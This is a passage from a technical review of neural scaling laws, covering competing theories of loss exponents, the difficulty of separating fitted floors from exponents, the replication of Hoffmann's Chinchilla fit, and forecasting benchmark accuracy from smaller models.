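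They first built a task that should meet these assumptions. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must report whether a particular set of three task bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The subtask frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with α = 0.4, so the predicted exponents are 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on up to 5 million examples. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, and the average over all subtasks fell as a power law. This confirms that the mechanism can work in a trained network, but it isn't evidence that language has this structure, because the researchers built the structure into the task.

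Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia language models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings, on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This fits the hypothesis if most tokens draw on many quanta, though they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

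They then tried to count the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how each parameter would have to change to improve each prediction. They clustered tokens that required similar changes, on the assumption that the model uses the same machinery to predict them. Many clusters made sense, such as one containing numbers that continue a numbered sequence. If cluster sizes reflect how often the model uses each quantum, a log-log plot of size against rank should have a slope of −(1+α). Loss had fallen with model size with an exponent α of 0.083, so the expected slope was −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

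This is weak support, because a slope between −1.04 and −1.44 is compatible with any α from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both Kaplan's exponent for parameters (0.076, fitted without a floor) and Hoffmann's (0.34, fitted with one). The clustering also assumes that each token depends on a single quantum, which the researchers consider unrealistic.

If the hypothesis is right, it explains why some test scores rise suddenly and others gradually. A score rises within a narrow range of compute when the test relies on one quantum, or on several of similar rank, and gradually when the relevant quanta are spread over many ranks. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text.

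The mathematics works even if the steps aren't perfectly sharp. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same two exponents for networks that learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. It uses a different model of the data, and the exponents appear as a limiting case.

### A frontier that moves down the ranking

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) puts the skill-based derivations into one framework. It writes the reducible loss as Σ p_k q_k, where p_k is pattern k's share and q_k runs from 0 if the model has mastered the pattern to 1 if it has not learned it at all. Adding parameters, data or training steps moves a frontier down the ranking of patterns, with q_k close to 0 above the frontier and close to 1 below it. The loss is then the total share of the patterns below the frontier, so deriving a scaling law means working out how fast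 the resource moves the frontier.

For data, the frontier advances as D^(1/(1+α)), as before, even if each pattern takes more than one example to learn. For parameters, Zou and colleagues assume it advances as N^γ, where γ is at most 1 and describes how efficiently a design uses its parameters. The loss then falls as N^(−γα).

When several resources are limited, they take the loss to be roughly the largest of the separate losses, because the scarcest resource limits how far the frontier can go. Hoffmann's law adds the losses instead. The sum of three positive terms is at most three times the largest, so both versions give the same exponents when all the resources grow in proportion to what each needs. Xu and colleagues reasoned similarly about repeated text. Extra passes over a corpus add no new rare skills, so a larger model helps only as far as the unique text contains more skills for it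 to learn.

Zou and colleagues also argue that the laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann do not contradict each other, because each is the best solution under a different bottleneck. This is hard to accept, since Porian and colleagues experimentally traced almost the whole difference between the two laws to miscounted compute and poorly tuned small models.

### The dimension of the data

A rival explanation has no discrete skills in it. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat a network as a device for approximating a smooth function. Suppose that the inputs vary in d independent ways, and divide the space of inputs into N small cubes with sides of length s. Filling the space takes N = s^(−d) cubes, so s = N^(−1/d). If the network fits a flat surface with an adjustable tilt inside each cube, its error there is proportional to s², and its squared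 error to s⁴. Therefore

loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the side length of the cubes takes 2^d times as many of them, so progress is slow when d is large. Here d is the "intrinsic dimension", the number of directions in which the data vary in ways that matter for the task. It is usually far smaller than the number of pixels or words in the input. Cross-entropy gives the same exponent as squared error, because its excess over its lowest achievable value is also roughly quadratic in small errors.

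Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on artificial data. They used a randomly initialised "teacher" network to label inputs that had 2 to 19 features, and trained "student" networks to imitate it. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' internal activity. The exponent was close to 4/d throughout. In a more demanding test, the teachers were sums of independent parts with separate inputs. A network can learn such parts separately, so the exponent should depend on the dimension of the largest part rather than the total dimension, and the results matched this prediction.

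The formula also worked fairly well for a simple image classifier, but not for language. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, whereas Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They note that this doesn't refute the theory, because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, and functions with special structure are easier to learn. The mismatch is larger with Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34, which allows for a floor, as the theory requires for real text, and implies only about 12 dimensions. With 90 dimensions, the theory predicts only that the exponent is at least 0.044, which is too loose a bound to be very useful for language.

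Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. The distance from a new point to the nearest of D training points shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the loss should again fall with an exponent proportional to 1/d. They call this regime resolution-limited, and it applies when the other resource is plentiful. In a second regime, the growing resource is plentiful and the other one sets the limit. For instance, a small network trained on far more data than it needs is already close to its own best loss, and the remaining gap comes from random variation in the training sample. The variance of a sample average falls as 1/D, so this gap has an exponent of 1 whatever the task.

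Their experiments agreed closely with the exponent of 1 across several network designs and datasets. The prediction for the resolution-limited regime, which is closer to how developers train large models, held in teacher-student experiments but less clearly on standard image datasets. Merging the classes of an image dataset into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it considerably. This fits the idea that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on what the network is trained to predict about them.

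The same paper connects the dimension account to the skill account. A linear model combines a fixed list of features, ranked here by how much the data vary along each. If the variation along the kth feature falls as k^(−(1+α)), and the model captures the first N features, the loss is the sum over the remaining features and falls as N^(−α), just as it does for skills. In a space of d dimensions, smoothness makes the variation fall off this way, with α proportional to 1/d. The power law that the skill account assumes therefore follows here from the geometry of the data.

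Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully solved a model of this type in 2022. Its data come from hidden features whose strengths follow a power law, and Michaud and colleagues note that it yields a joint law for parameters and data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that in this family of models, the scarce resource has an exponent that depends on the data, while the plentiful one has an exponent of 1. When one resource is the bottleneck, the exponent α is the same for parameters and for data, because D examples determine about D features. The mathematics is much firmer than in the skill account, but it describes linear models trained on squared error, which are very different from a transformer that predicts tokens.

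### Exponents that do not depend on the data

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, question the assumption in these accounts that a small model leaves rare features out. A network's width, m, is the number of values it uses to represent each token internally. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, the network could represent only m features. Networks represent many more by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

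The team studied a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then rebuilds it. They controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting the training method. With little superposition, the network kept the most common features and dropped the rest. The loss then followed the Zipf sum, and it was a power law only if the feature frequencies followed one. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. When many directions share a space of m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so the loss fell as 1/m for several quite different frequency distributions. The exponent rose above 1 only when the distribution was very skewed.

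In four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between the directions assigned to different tokens was roughly proportional to 1/m. The fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to 1 but differs from it by more than the stated error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 review, notes that the overlap measurements cover only the final layer, so they don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. It suggests changing the width or the feature statistics and checking whether interference predicts the change in loss.

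Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add two more mechanisms and propose

L = E + c₁/m + c₂/ℓ + c₃/τ^(1/3)

where ℓ is the number of layers and τ, from here on, is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The second term assumes that the layers make similar, partly independent corrections, so that averaging over ℓ of them leaves an error proportional to 1/ℓ. The last comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. When one token is nearly certain, the scores have to grow very large, and the signal that drives them weakens as they do. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives the exponent of 1/3 for an intermediate stage of training, and *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same exponent when the softmax is inside the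 attention mechanism.

A transformer has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters. At the best shape, ℓ grows in proportion to m, so N grows as m³, and the first two terms of this formula together fall as N^(−1/3). If the model sees each token once, training time is roughly proportional to D, so the last term falls as D^(−1/3). The joint law's rule for combining its two exponents, 1/b = 1/α + 1/β, then gives 1/b = 3 + 3, so loss falls with compute as C^(−1/6). That exponent, 0.167, lies between the 0.155 and 0.178 from the original and revised versions of Hoffmann's law.

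In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu tested the formula by fitting it to about 200 of Hoffmann's training runs, with the exponents left free. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The first two agree with the theory. The third is close to the predicted 1/3 but more than three standard errors below it, perhaps because data and training time are only roughly proportional. Liu and Gore also found good agreement with Farseer, an independently trained family of models. In both cases they were explaining exponents that other researchers had already published, which is an easier test than predicting new ones.

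Liu and Gore conclude that the number of steps limits training more than the supply of text does, and that reusing text may therefore be enough for further progress. But in the experiments on repeated text, more passes eventually raised the loss.

### Comparing the predictions

If the data set the exponent, it should be possible to measure something about a body of text and calculate the exponent before training any series of models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, come closest to doing this. They use two properties of a text:

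- The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its limit as n^(−g).

Random noise in a correlation measured from D tokens is about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to the distance n where their strength, n^(−β), equals that noise. This distance is n = D^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use all the context within this range, its reducible loss comes from not using the context further back, and falls as n^(−g), which equals D^(−g/(2β)).

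For TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, they measured g = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141 ± 0.025. Transformers trained on the two sets improved at close to the predicted rates. With the same two constants, the separate curves for different context lengths also fell onto a single curve, which is a stricter check than matching one slope. No constant in the formula comes from fitting the scaling curve, although estimating g requires a trained model.

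The main limitation is the small scale of these experiments, in which the useful context reached only a few tens of tokens. Both exponents are also well below 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. In their view, the scaling depends on the statistics of the text early on, when predictions are still spread over many tokens, and later it depends mainly on the softmax. They report that the loss of language models fits exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 early in training and later falls more steeply, with an exponent of around 1/3.

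*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) connects word frequencies to this kind of argument. Under broad assumptions, Zipf's law implies a law for how vocabulary grows with text length, which implies a law for how entropy grows. The entropy law then implies a scaling law.

However, the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points joined at random by some 50,000 links. Every point has a similar number of links, so nothing in the data follows a power law. The loss still did, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. This counts against any theory that requires a power law in the data. It does not clearly support the softmax theory either,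 because each point has about 13 equally likely next steps. The predictions are therefore far from certain, and the mechanism behind the exponent of 1/3 should not apply.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on text generated by simpler and simpler language models, ending with one that considers only pairs of adjacent tokens. The exponent for parameters changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. A universal exponent for parameters should not have changed, at least if all the trained models were large and well trained enough for the theory to apply.

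The theories also differ in how they relate the exponent for parameters to the one for data:

| Account | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete skills (Michaud and colleagues) | α | α/(1+α), always smaller |
| Learning frontiers (Zou and colleagues) | γα | α/(1+α) |
| Dimension of the data (Sharma and Kaplan; Bahri and colleagues) | about 4/d | about 4/d |
| Linear models with power-law features | α | α |
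| Superposition and softmax (Liu and Gore) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Statistics of language (Cagnetta and colleagues) | no prediction | g/(2β), or 0.14 to 0.19 |

Hoffmann's original fit has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given 0.34 for parameters, the skill account predicts 0.25 for data, which is fairly close. But the revised fit has 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, and Kaplan's separate laws have 0.076 and 0.095. In both cases the data exponent is larger, which the simple skill account rules out. Sharma and Kaplan noted in 2020 that the data exponent was usually the larger of the two.

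The frontier version can avoid the problem with a γ below 1. The revised fit would need a γ of about 0.6, and Kaplan's laws about 0.7. Larger models would then need more parameters for each additional skill, which is plausible, but no one has measured γ independently of the exponents it is meant to explain. The revised fit supports the accounts with equal exponents, while Kaplan's laws count mildly against them. Current measurements of language models are too uncertain to settle the matter, since refitting the same training runs changed the exponent for data from 0.28 to 0.37.

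### Repeated attempts at a problem

Hutter's sum of exponentials also describes a trained model making many attempts at the same problems. Suppose a program can check the answers, so a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as roughly e^(−rk), where r is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The average failure rate over a whole test can fall much more slowly, because the easy problems are soon solved and the hard ones remain. After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems have a success rate of around 1/k or less per attempt.

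The shape of the average depends on how many such problems there are. Suppose that the share of problems with a success rate below r is r^g, for some positive g. Averaging the failure rate over all the problems then gives approximately

average failure rate ≈ Γ(1+g) k^(−g)

where Γ is the gamma function, here just a constant a little below 1 when g is between 0 and 1. This is a power law in the number of attempts, and g, which describes how common very hard problems are, is its exponent.

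With g = 0.3, half of the problems have a success rate below 10%, and one in eight has a success rate below 0.1%. The average success rate on a single attempt is 23%. Compare this test with one on which every problem has a success rate of exactly 23%:

| Attempts | Failure rate, identical problems | Failure rate, varied problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 44% |
| 100 | less than one in 100 billion | 22.5% |
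| 1,000 | practically zero | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 5.7% |

The two tests look the same with one attempt per problem. With more attempts, the failure rate on the varied test roughly halves for each tenfold increase, while a hundred attempts solve essentially every problem on the identical one.

This power law requires many very hard problems, just as Hutter's model requires a long tail of rare items. If no problem had a success rate below one in a thousand, the power law would end after a few thousand attempts, and the failure rate would then fall exponentially. If some problems had a success rate of exactly zero, the failure rate would level off at those problems' share of the test.

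## How accurately can the floor and the exponent be estimated?

When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's training runs, the exponent for data changed enough to favour a different theory of where exponents come from. Exponents are hard to measure because a fit has to find the floor at the same time, and a change in one can nearly cancel a change in the other. Compare two laws, with compute C measured relative to the smallest training run:

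first law: L = 1.7 + 2.0 C^(−0.15)

second law: L = 1.5 + 2.2 C^(−0.128)

| Compute | First law | Second law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 3.12 | 3.14 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 2.72 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 0.00 |
| 10^5 | 2.06 | 2.00 | −0.05 |
| 10^8 | 1.83 | 1.71 | −0.12 |
| No limit | 1.70 | 1.50 | −0.20 |

Over the range from 1 to 1,000, the curves differ by at most about 0.02 nats, less than 1% of the loss. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) reports that changing only the random seed can change a model's loss by up to 4%. A researcher with a few runs in this range therefore couldn't tell whether the floor was 1.5 or 1.7.

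The disagreement further out is larger than it looks because the curves are so flat there. Under the second law, it takes about one thirty-third of the compute to reach the loss that the first law predicts at C = 10^8. A loss of 1.70 requires a C of about 1.4 × 10^8 under the second law and is unreachable at any C under the first.

The slope of the loss against the natural logarithm of compute is −b(L − E), or minus the exponent times the reducible loss. Measurements determine this product much better than either factor. In the middle of the thousandfold range, the product is 0.15 × 1.19 for the first law and 0.128 × 1.41 for the second, or about 0.18 for both. A higher floor leaves less reducible loss, so the exponent must be larger to produce the same slope.

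Only the bend of the curve can separate the two factors. Take three runs, each with the same multiple of the previous one's compute, and call their losses L₁, L₂ and L₃. The reducible loss shrinks by the same factor each time, so (L₁ − E)(L₃ − E) = (L₂ − E)², and solving for the floor gives

E = (L₁L₃ − L₂²)/(L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

The denominator measures the bend and would be zero if the three points lay on a straight line. For the first law at C = 1, 32 and 1,000, the formula correctly gives a floor of 1.70. If the middle loss is 0.01 nats too high, the estimated floor drops to 1.62 and the exponent to 0.14. If the three runs cover only a tenfold range, the same error gives a floor of 0.59 and an exponent of 0.09.

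More runs average out independent errors but not biases. For example, Porian and colleagues found that small models were poorly tuned in Kaplan's set-up. This raised the left-hand end of the curve, and fitting alone can't separate that effect from a real difference in floor and exponent.

### The trade-off in published fits

*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) fixes the floor at 1.55, the value its fault-free runs suggested. Setting it at 1.85 instead changed little except one exponent, which came out at about 0.3, in line with other published values. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without a floor. Including the floor nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They also point out that drawing a straight line requires a very accurate estimate of the floor, which usually isn't available until someone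 has fitted the whole curve.

*M3* (2026), which describes a model of financial markets, shows how uncertain the estimates can be in a small study. From 20 training runs, it estimates a floor of 5.37, with a 95% interval of 4.97 to 5.56, and an exponent for parameters of 0.38, with an interval of 0.26 to 0.51. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which refits the law to many artificial versions of the data and records how much the constants vary. They hold only if the formula is right, and they leave out variation between seeds because each setting was run only once.

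Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied how this uncertainty affects forecasts. They fitted the joint law to four published series of training runs in the standard way, starting an optimiser from a grid of initial guesses and keeping the best result. They then searched for other sets of constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training budget, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits.

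Part of that spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard method left the fitting error 2% to 180% above its minimum. Better optimisation would not remove all of it. On an artificial series, two fits within 1% of the best possible fitting error still differed by a factor of 75.

### The best fit and the best forecast

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found a case where the power law that best fitted early results did not best predict later ones. They trained a vision transformer on Google's private collection of 300 million photographs and measured its error rate on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, after giving it ten labelled examples of each class. Power laws with a floor and exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the results from the first 500 million training examples almost equally well, and 0.24 fitted best. However, the law with an exponent of 0.40 best predicted the model's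 error after it had seen 1 to 2 billion examples.

With an exponent of 0.40, ten times the data removes 60% of the reducible error, compared with 42% for 0.24. But the researchers could tell that 0.40 was the better value only after seeing the later points, so the example shows that a good fit can be misleading, but doesn't provide a way to choose the exponent in advance.

They proposed judging formulas by extrapolation error. Fit each formula to the first half of the range, use it to predict the second half, and take the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual errors. The logarithm gives a 2% mistake the same weight whether the error rate is high or low. They compared four formulas on about 90 tasks, including their own formula with a chance level. The ranges below are approximate percentage errors for three of the formulas:

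| Tasks | Pure power law | Power law with a floor | Formula with a chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (5) | 17–26% | 1.3–5.6% | 1.0–3.0% |
| Language modelling (5) | 1.5–2.3% | 0.06–0.19% | 0.03–0.19% |
| BIG-Bench (10) | 0.4–3.2% | 0.4–3.2% | 0.2–1.8% |

The other 72 tasks were image classification, and their formula made the best prediction on more than 70% of them. On BIG-Bench, it tied with the fourth formula, an older one from research on translation. Including a floor makes the largest difference in the table. The formula also affected the exponent. For the language models, the two formulas in the right-hand columns gave exponents near 1/3, while the pure power law gave a much smaller one.

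These tests are less demanding than they sound, because each required a prediction at no more than twice the scale of the fitted data, and the 72 image tasks came from only six networks. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of uncertainty about the exponent grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance. If the exponent is off by 0.02, the predicted reducible error is off by about 1.4% at twice the scale of the fitted data, 12% at 300 times and 32% at a million times. Uncertainty about the floor adds to this.

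### The replication of Hoffmann's fit

Hoffmann and colleagues had not published their losses, so *Chinchilla Scaling* recovered them from a chart. Each point's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats. Of the 245 runs recovered this way, the paper left out five that had trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, where losses were up to 70% higher than for other models with similar compute. It fitted the joint law to the other 240.

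| Constant | Hoffmann's fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| Prefactor for parameters, A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| Prefactor for data, B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The floor and the data exponent rose together, as the trade-off would suggest. The prefactor B grew fivefold and has a very large standard error, because raising the prefactor and the exponent together barely changes the predicted losses over the range of the data. About 0.23 nats of Chinchilla's loss is reducible under the original constants, and about 0.16 under the revised ones. Even in the refit, a 95% interval for the floor extends about 0.06 nats either way, which is more than a third of the 0.16 nats estimated to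 be reducible.

Hoffmann's paper reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent in the last row. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 runs, but Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed the cause. Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. An optimiser usually stops once its improvements become very small, so this one stopped too early. The same thing happened in each round of the bootstrap, so the constants stayed close to their starting values and hardly varied between rounds, which made the result look extremely precise.

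The paper also rounds the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, that alone makes the data term about 13% too large. Anyone who copied the formula from the paper got this error along with the others.

### Choices that change the result

Others could detect these mistakes only because Hoffmann's paper described its method and plotted its runs. Many scaling papers do neither. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 of them and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 shared analysis code, and 17 shared scores or checkpoints. Most of those that stated their number of data points used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters, and most reported no meaningful check of the fitted law.

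To see how much the unreported choices matter, Li and colleagues refitted the joint law to three sets of runs: the ones recovered from Hoffmann's chart, those of Porian and colleagues, and their own, with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Nearly every choice changed the result:

- When they started the optimiser from Hoffmann's published constants, on the recovered runs, it returned almost exactly those constants. A full grid of starting points found a better fit elsewhere.
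- When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the best ratio for large budgets came out below 18. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it came out above 22.
- Using one learning rate for every model size, instead of finding the best one for each, changed the law dramatically.
- Changing how the fit weighs large and small misses had a smaller effect, but still led to a wide range of recommended model sizes.

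The second result is the most worrying, because estimates from an experiment designed around the rule of 20 tokens per parameter may partly reflect that design.

Choshen and colleagues studied the same problem on a larger scale. They collected training records from 485 published models and estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws, each time predicting the largest models in a family from the smaller ones. The best predictions were typically off by about 4%, close to the variation between seeds. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18%. Scaling laws are therefore useful for forecasting, even when their constants are uncertain.

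The five constants also varied together across families. Three combinations of them accounted for 99.5% of the variation, and the two prefactors rose and fell with their exponents. Choshen and colleagues suggest that a formula with fewer constants might work as well. The correlation could be a real regularity of language models, but the trade-off within each fit would also produce it.

Researchers disagree about whether to fit scaling laws to checkpoints from the middle of training. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed these checkpoints for Kaplan's error. Choshen and colleagues found that including them made predictions much more accurate, as long as the earliest ones were left out. For some model families, dropping checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens reduced errors from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. Li and colleagues found that including checkpoints sometimes made fits more stable,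 but not reliably. Forecasting loss and estimating the best model size may call for different data, because a loss forecast can be accurate enough despite a bias that would distort the estimate of model size.

### Whether a fitted floor is a real one

More precise data would not help if the formula had the wrong shape. In *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (November 2026), Ignatov argues that this problem affects fitted floors in general. He collected 117 published curves of error against a resource, such as compute or response time, with a median of 11 models per curve. When he fitted power laws with a floor, the floor typically made up about 96% of the error, so the models appeared to have almost no room to improve.

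He then simulated curves whose true floor was exactly zero, with the same typical number and spacing of points, and fitted the same formula. The fitted floor made up anything from 1% to 98% of the error, depending only on an index of the curve's shape. A slowly bending curve with no floor could therefore produce the 96% he found in the published data. Forecasting accuracy did not settle the matter, because a different formula with the same number of constants had a median error of 2.57% on held-out points, compared with 2.60% for the power law.

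Ignatov concludes that a fitted floor is not a direct measurement of irreducible error. The simulation supports this, but it doesn't show that real floors are zero. Text has positive entropy, so a language model's loss must have a floor above zero. Hoffmann's grid of runs, which varied parameters and data separately, also constrains the curve far better than 11 models do. Still, the standard error of 0.03 on the refitted floor is valid only if the joint law has the right form well beyond the largest run, and no one can check that from the runs.

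### Where an accuracy curve levels off

The ceiling of an S-shaped accuracy curve poses the same problem in a worse form. Far below the midpoint M, the logistic curve in log compute is approximately

accuracy ≈ chance + (ceiling − chance)(C/M)^b

so a lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint gives nearly the same scores. The two curves in this table both start from a chance level of 25%. The first has a ceiling of 95% and a steepness of 0.5. The second has a ceiling of 75%, a steepness of 0.54 and a midpoint at about a third of the compute.

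| Compute, relative to first midpoint | Ceiling of 95% | Ceiling of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| 1/100 | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| 1/10 | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 78.2% | 68.0% |
| 100 | 88.6% | 72.8% |

Up to a tenth of the midpoint, the curves agree to within about 0.2 points, while chance alone moves a score on a 500-question test by about 2 points. Even at the midpoint, the curves are only 3 points apart. Researchers can estimate the ceiling from the curve only if they have models well past the midpoint, when there is less left to forecast.

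A flat stretch may mean that a curve has levelled off for good or that its steep part has not yet begun, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. On a multiple-choice test, comparing the score with the chance level usually shows which is the case, but many other measures have no such reference point.

Lee and colleagues generate a huge number of artificial scaling curves, some with breaks or temporary rises in error, and train a transformer to predict the later part of each curve from the earlier part. Given real measurements, the transformer outputs a probability distribution over future values instead of a single curve. They report better forecasts and better uncertainty estimates than earlier methods gave, especially when there are few data points.

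However, the distribution depends on which artificial curves the transformer was trained on. When a curve had been falling, the researchers never had the transformer predict past a future break, because almost anything could happen there and the forecasts would become too vague to use. The stated uncertainty therefore assumes that the present trend will continue and leaves out the chance that it will break.

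An audit of the answer key can estimate the ceiling without fitting a curve. Reviewers check a random sample of questions for wrong answers in the key and ambiguous wording. If they find 15 faulty questions in a sample of 300, the estimated fault rate is 5%, give or take about 2.5 points. Truong and colleagues cite a 5% estimate for GSM8K, which suggests a ceiling of roughly 95%. For a test like the one in the table, this audit would rule out the 75% curve before any model reached the midpoint.

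Models can still answer some faulty questions correctly, so the ceiling may be higher than 100% minus the fault rate. If half of the 5% had wrong keys and a strong model always lost the point on them, and the other half were ambiguous and it lost the point half the time, the ceiling would be about 96%. This difference matters more for HellaSwag, where an estimated 36% of items are faulty. If models lost the point on all of them, none could score above 64%. A model that clearly scored higher would show that many of the flaws are harmless.

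### Making a fit trustworthy

The most valuable precaution is to cover a wide range of compute, because the bend that lets a fit separate the floor from the exponent is hard to see in a narrow range. The runs should also cover a wide range of tokens per parameter. Choshen and colleagues recommend at least five model sizes and note that several small models can be more useful than one large model, because one unlucky run can distort a fit. If the budget allows, a developer can also train the target model for about 30% of its planned run and extrapolate.

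The fit should then include a range of floors. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* refits the other constants at each of a series of candidate floors and discards any floor above the lowest loss a model has reached. It calculates its other results across the remaining range. This is sensible for a fit with 11 constants and 28 measurements, but the range does not include variation between seeds or possible errors in the formula.

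Another approach removes the floor from the fit. *Skaling* (2026) compares pairs of runs in which one had at least as much of both resources as the other and reached a lower loss. The floor is the same for both runs, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The method fits the remaining constants to these differences, then estimates the floor from the losses. It reduced most of the joint law's extrapolation errors on two datasets. The subtraction adds no new information about the floor, and part of the improvement came from giving more weight to the extreme runs.

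Mlodozeniec and Frei check for local optima more thoroughly. Their algorithm divides the space of possible constants into boxes and calculates the lowest fitting error that any point in each box could have. It discards boxes that can't beat the best fit so far and splits the others into smaller ones. It can guarantee that the final fit is close to the best possible, and it can find the highest and lowest forecasts among all fits of nearly equal quality. For laws with three constants, each of these limits took less than a minute to compute. For the five-constant joint law, guaranteed limits at a useful precision still took too much computation.

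None of these checks replaces a test on larger models. At a minimum, a study should leave its largest runs out of the fit and report how well the law predicts them. A forecast published before the training run is stronger evidence, because no one can adjust the formula afterwards. *About Delphi*, from Marin, a team that trains open models, describes such a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and was based on runs that used 300 times less compute than the model.

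Such a test also gives information about the floor that the original runs don't. The laws with floors of 1.7 and 1.5 are practically indistinguishable up to C = 1,000, but they differ by about 3% at 300 times that budget, so a run at that scale with a measurement error of 0.2% would rule out at least one of them.

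## Can benchmark accuracy be predicted from smaller models?

Developers usually use two-step prediction to forecast benchmark accuracy, because a loss forecast alone, even one as accurate as Marin's for Delphi, isn't enough to predict a model's score. They fit a law for loss against compute and a second curve for accuracy against loss, then put the loss forecast from the first into the second.

### How an error in the loss becomes an error in the score

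The second curve is usually logistic, but with loss rather than log compute on the horizontal axis:

accuracy = chance + (ceiling − chance)/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between chance and ceiling, and k is the steepness. If s is the share of the distance from chance to ceiling that a model has covered, the slope of this curve is −k(ceiling − chance)s(1 − s), which is largest in the middle. An invented four-choice test with a ceiling of 100%, k = 6 and L₀ = 1 shows what happens when the first step puts the loss 0.03 too high:

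| True loss | True accuracy | Forecast accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 28.6% | 28.0% | −0.6 |
| 1.2 | 42.4% | 40.1% | −2.3 |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 59.1% | −3.4 |
| 0.8 | 82.6% | 80.1% | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 96.4% | 95.8% | −0.7 |

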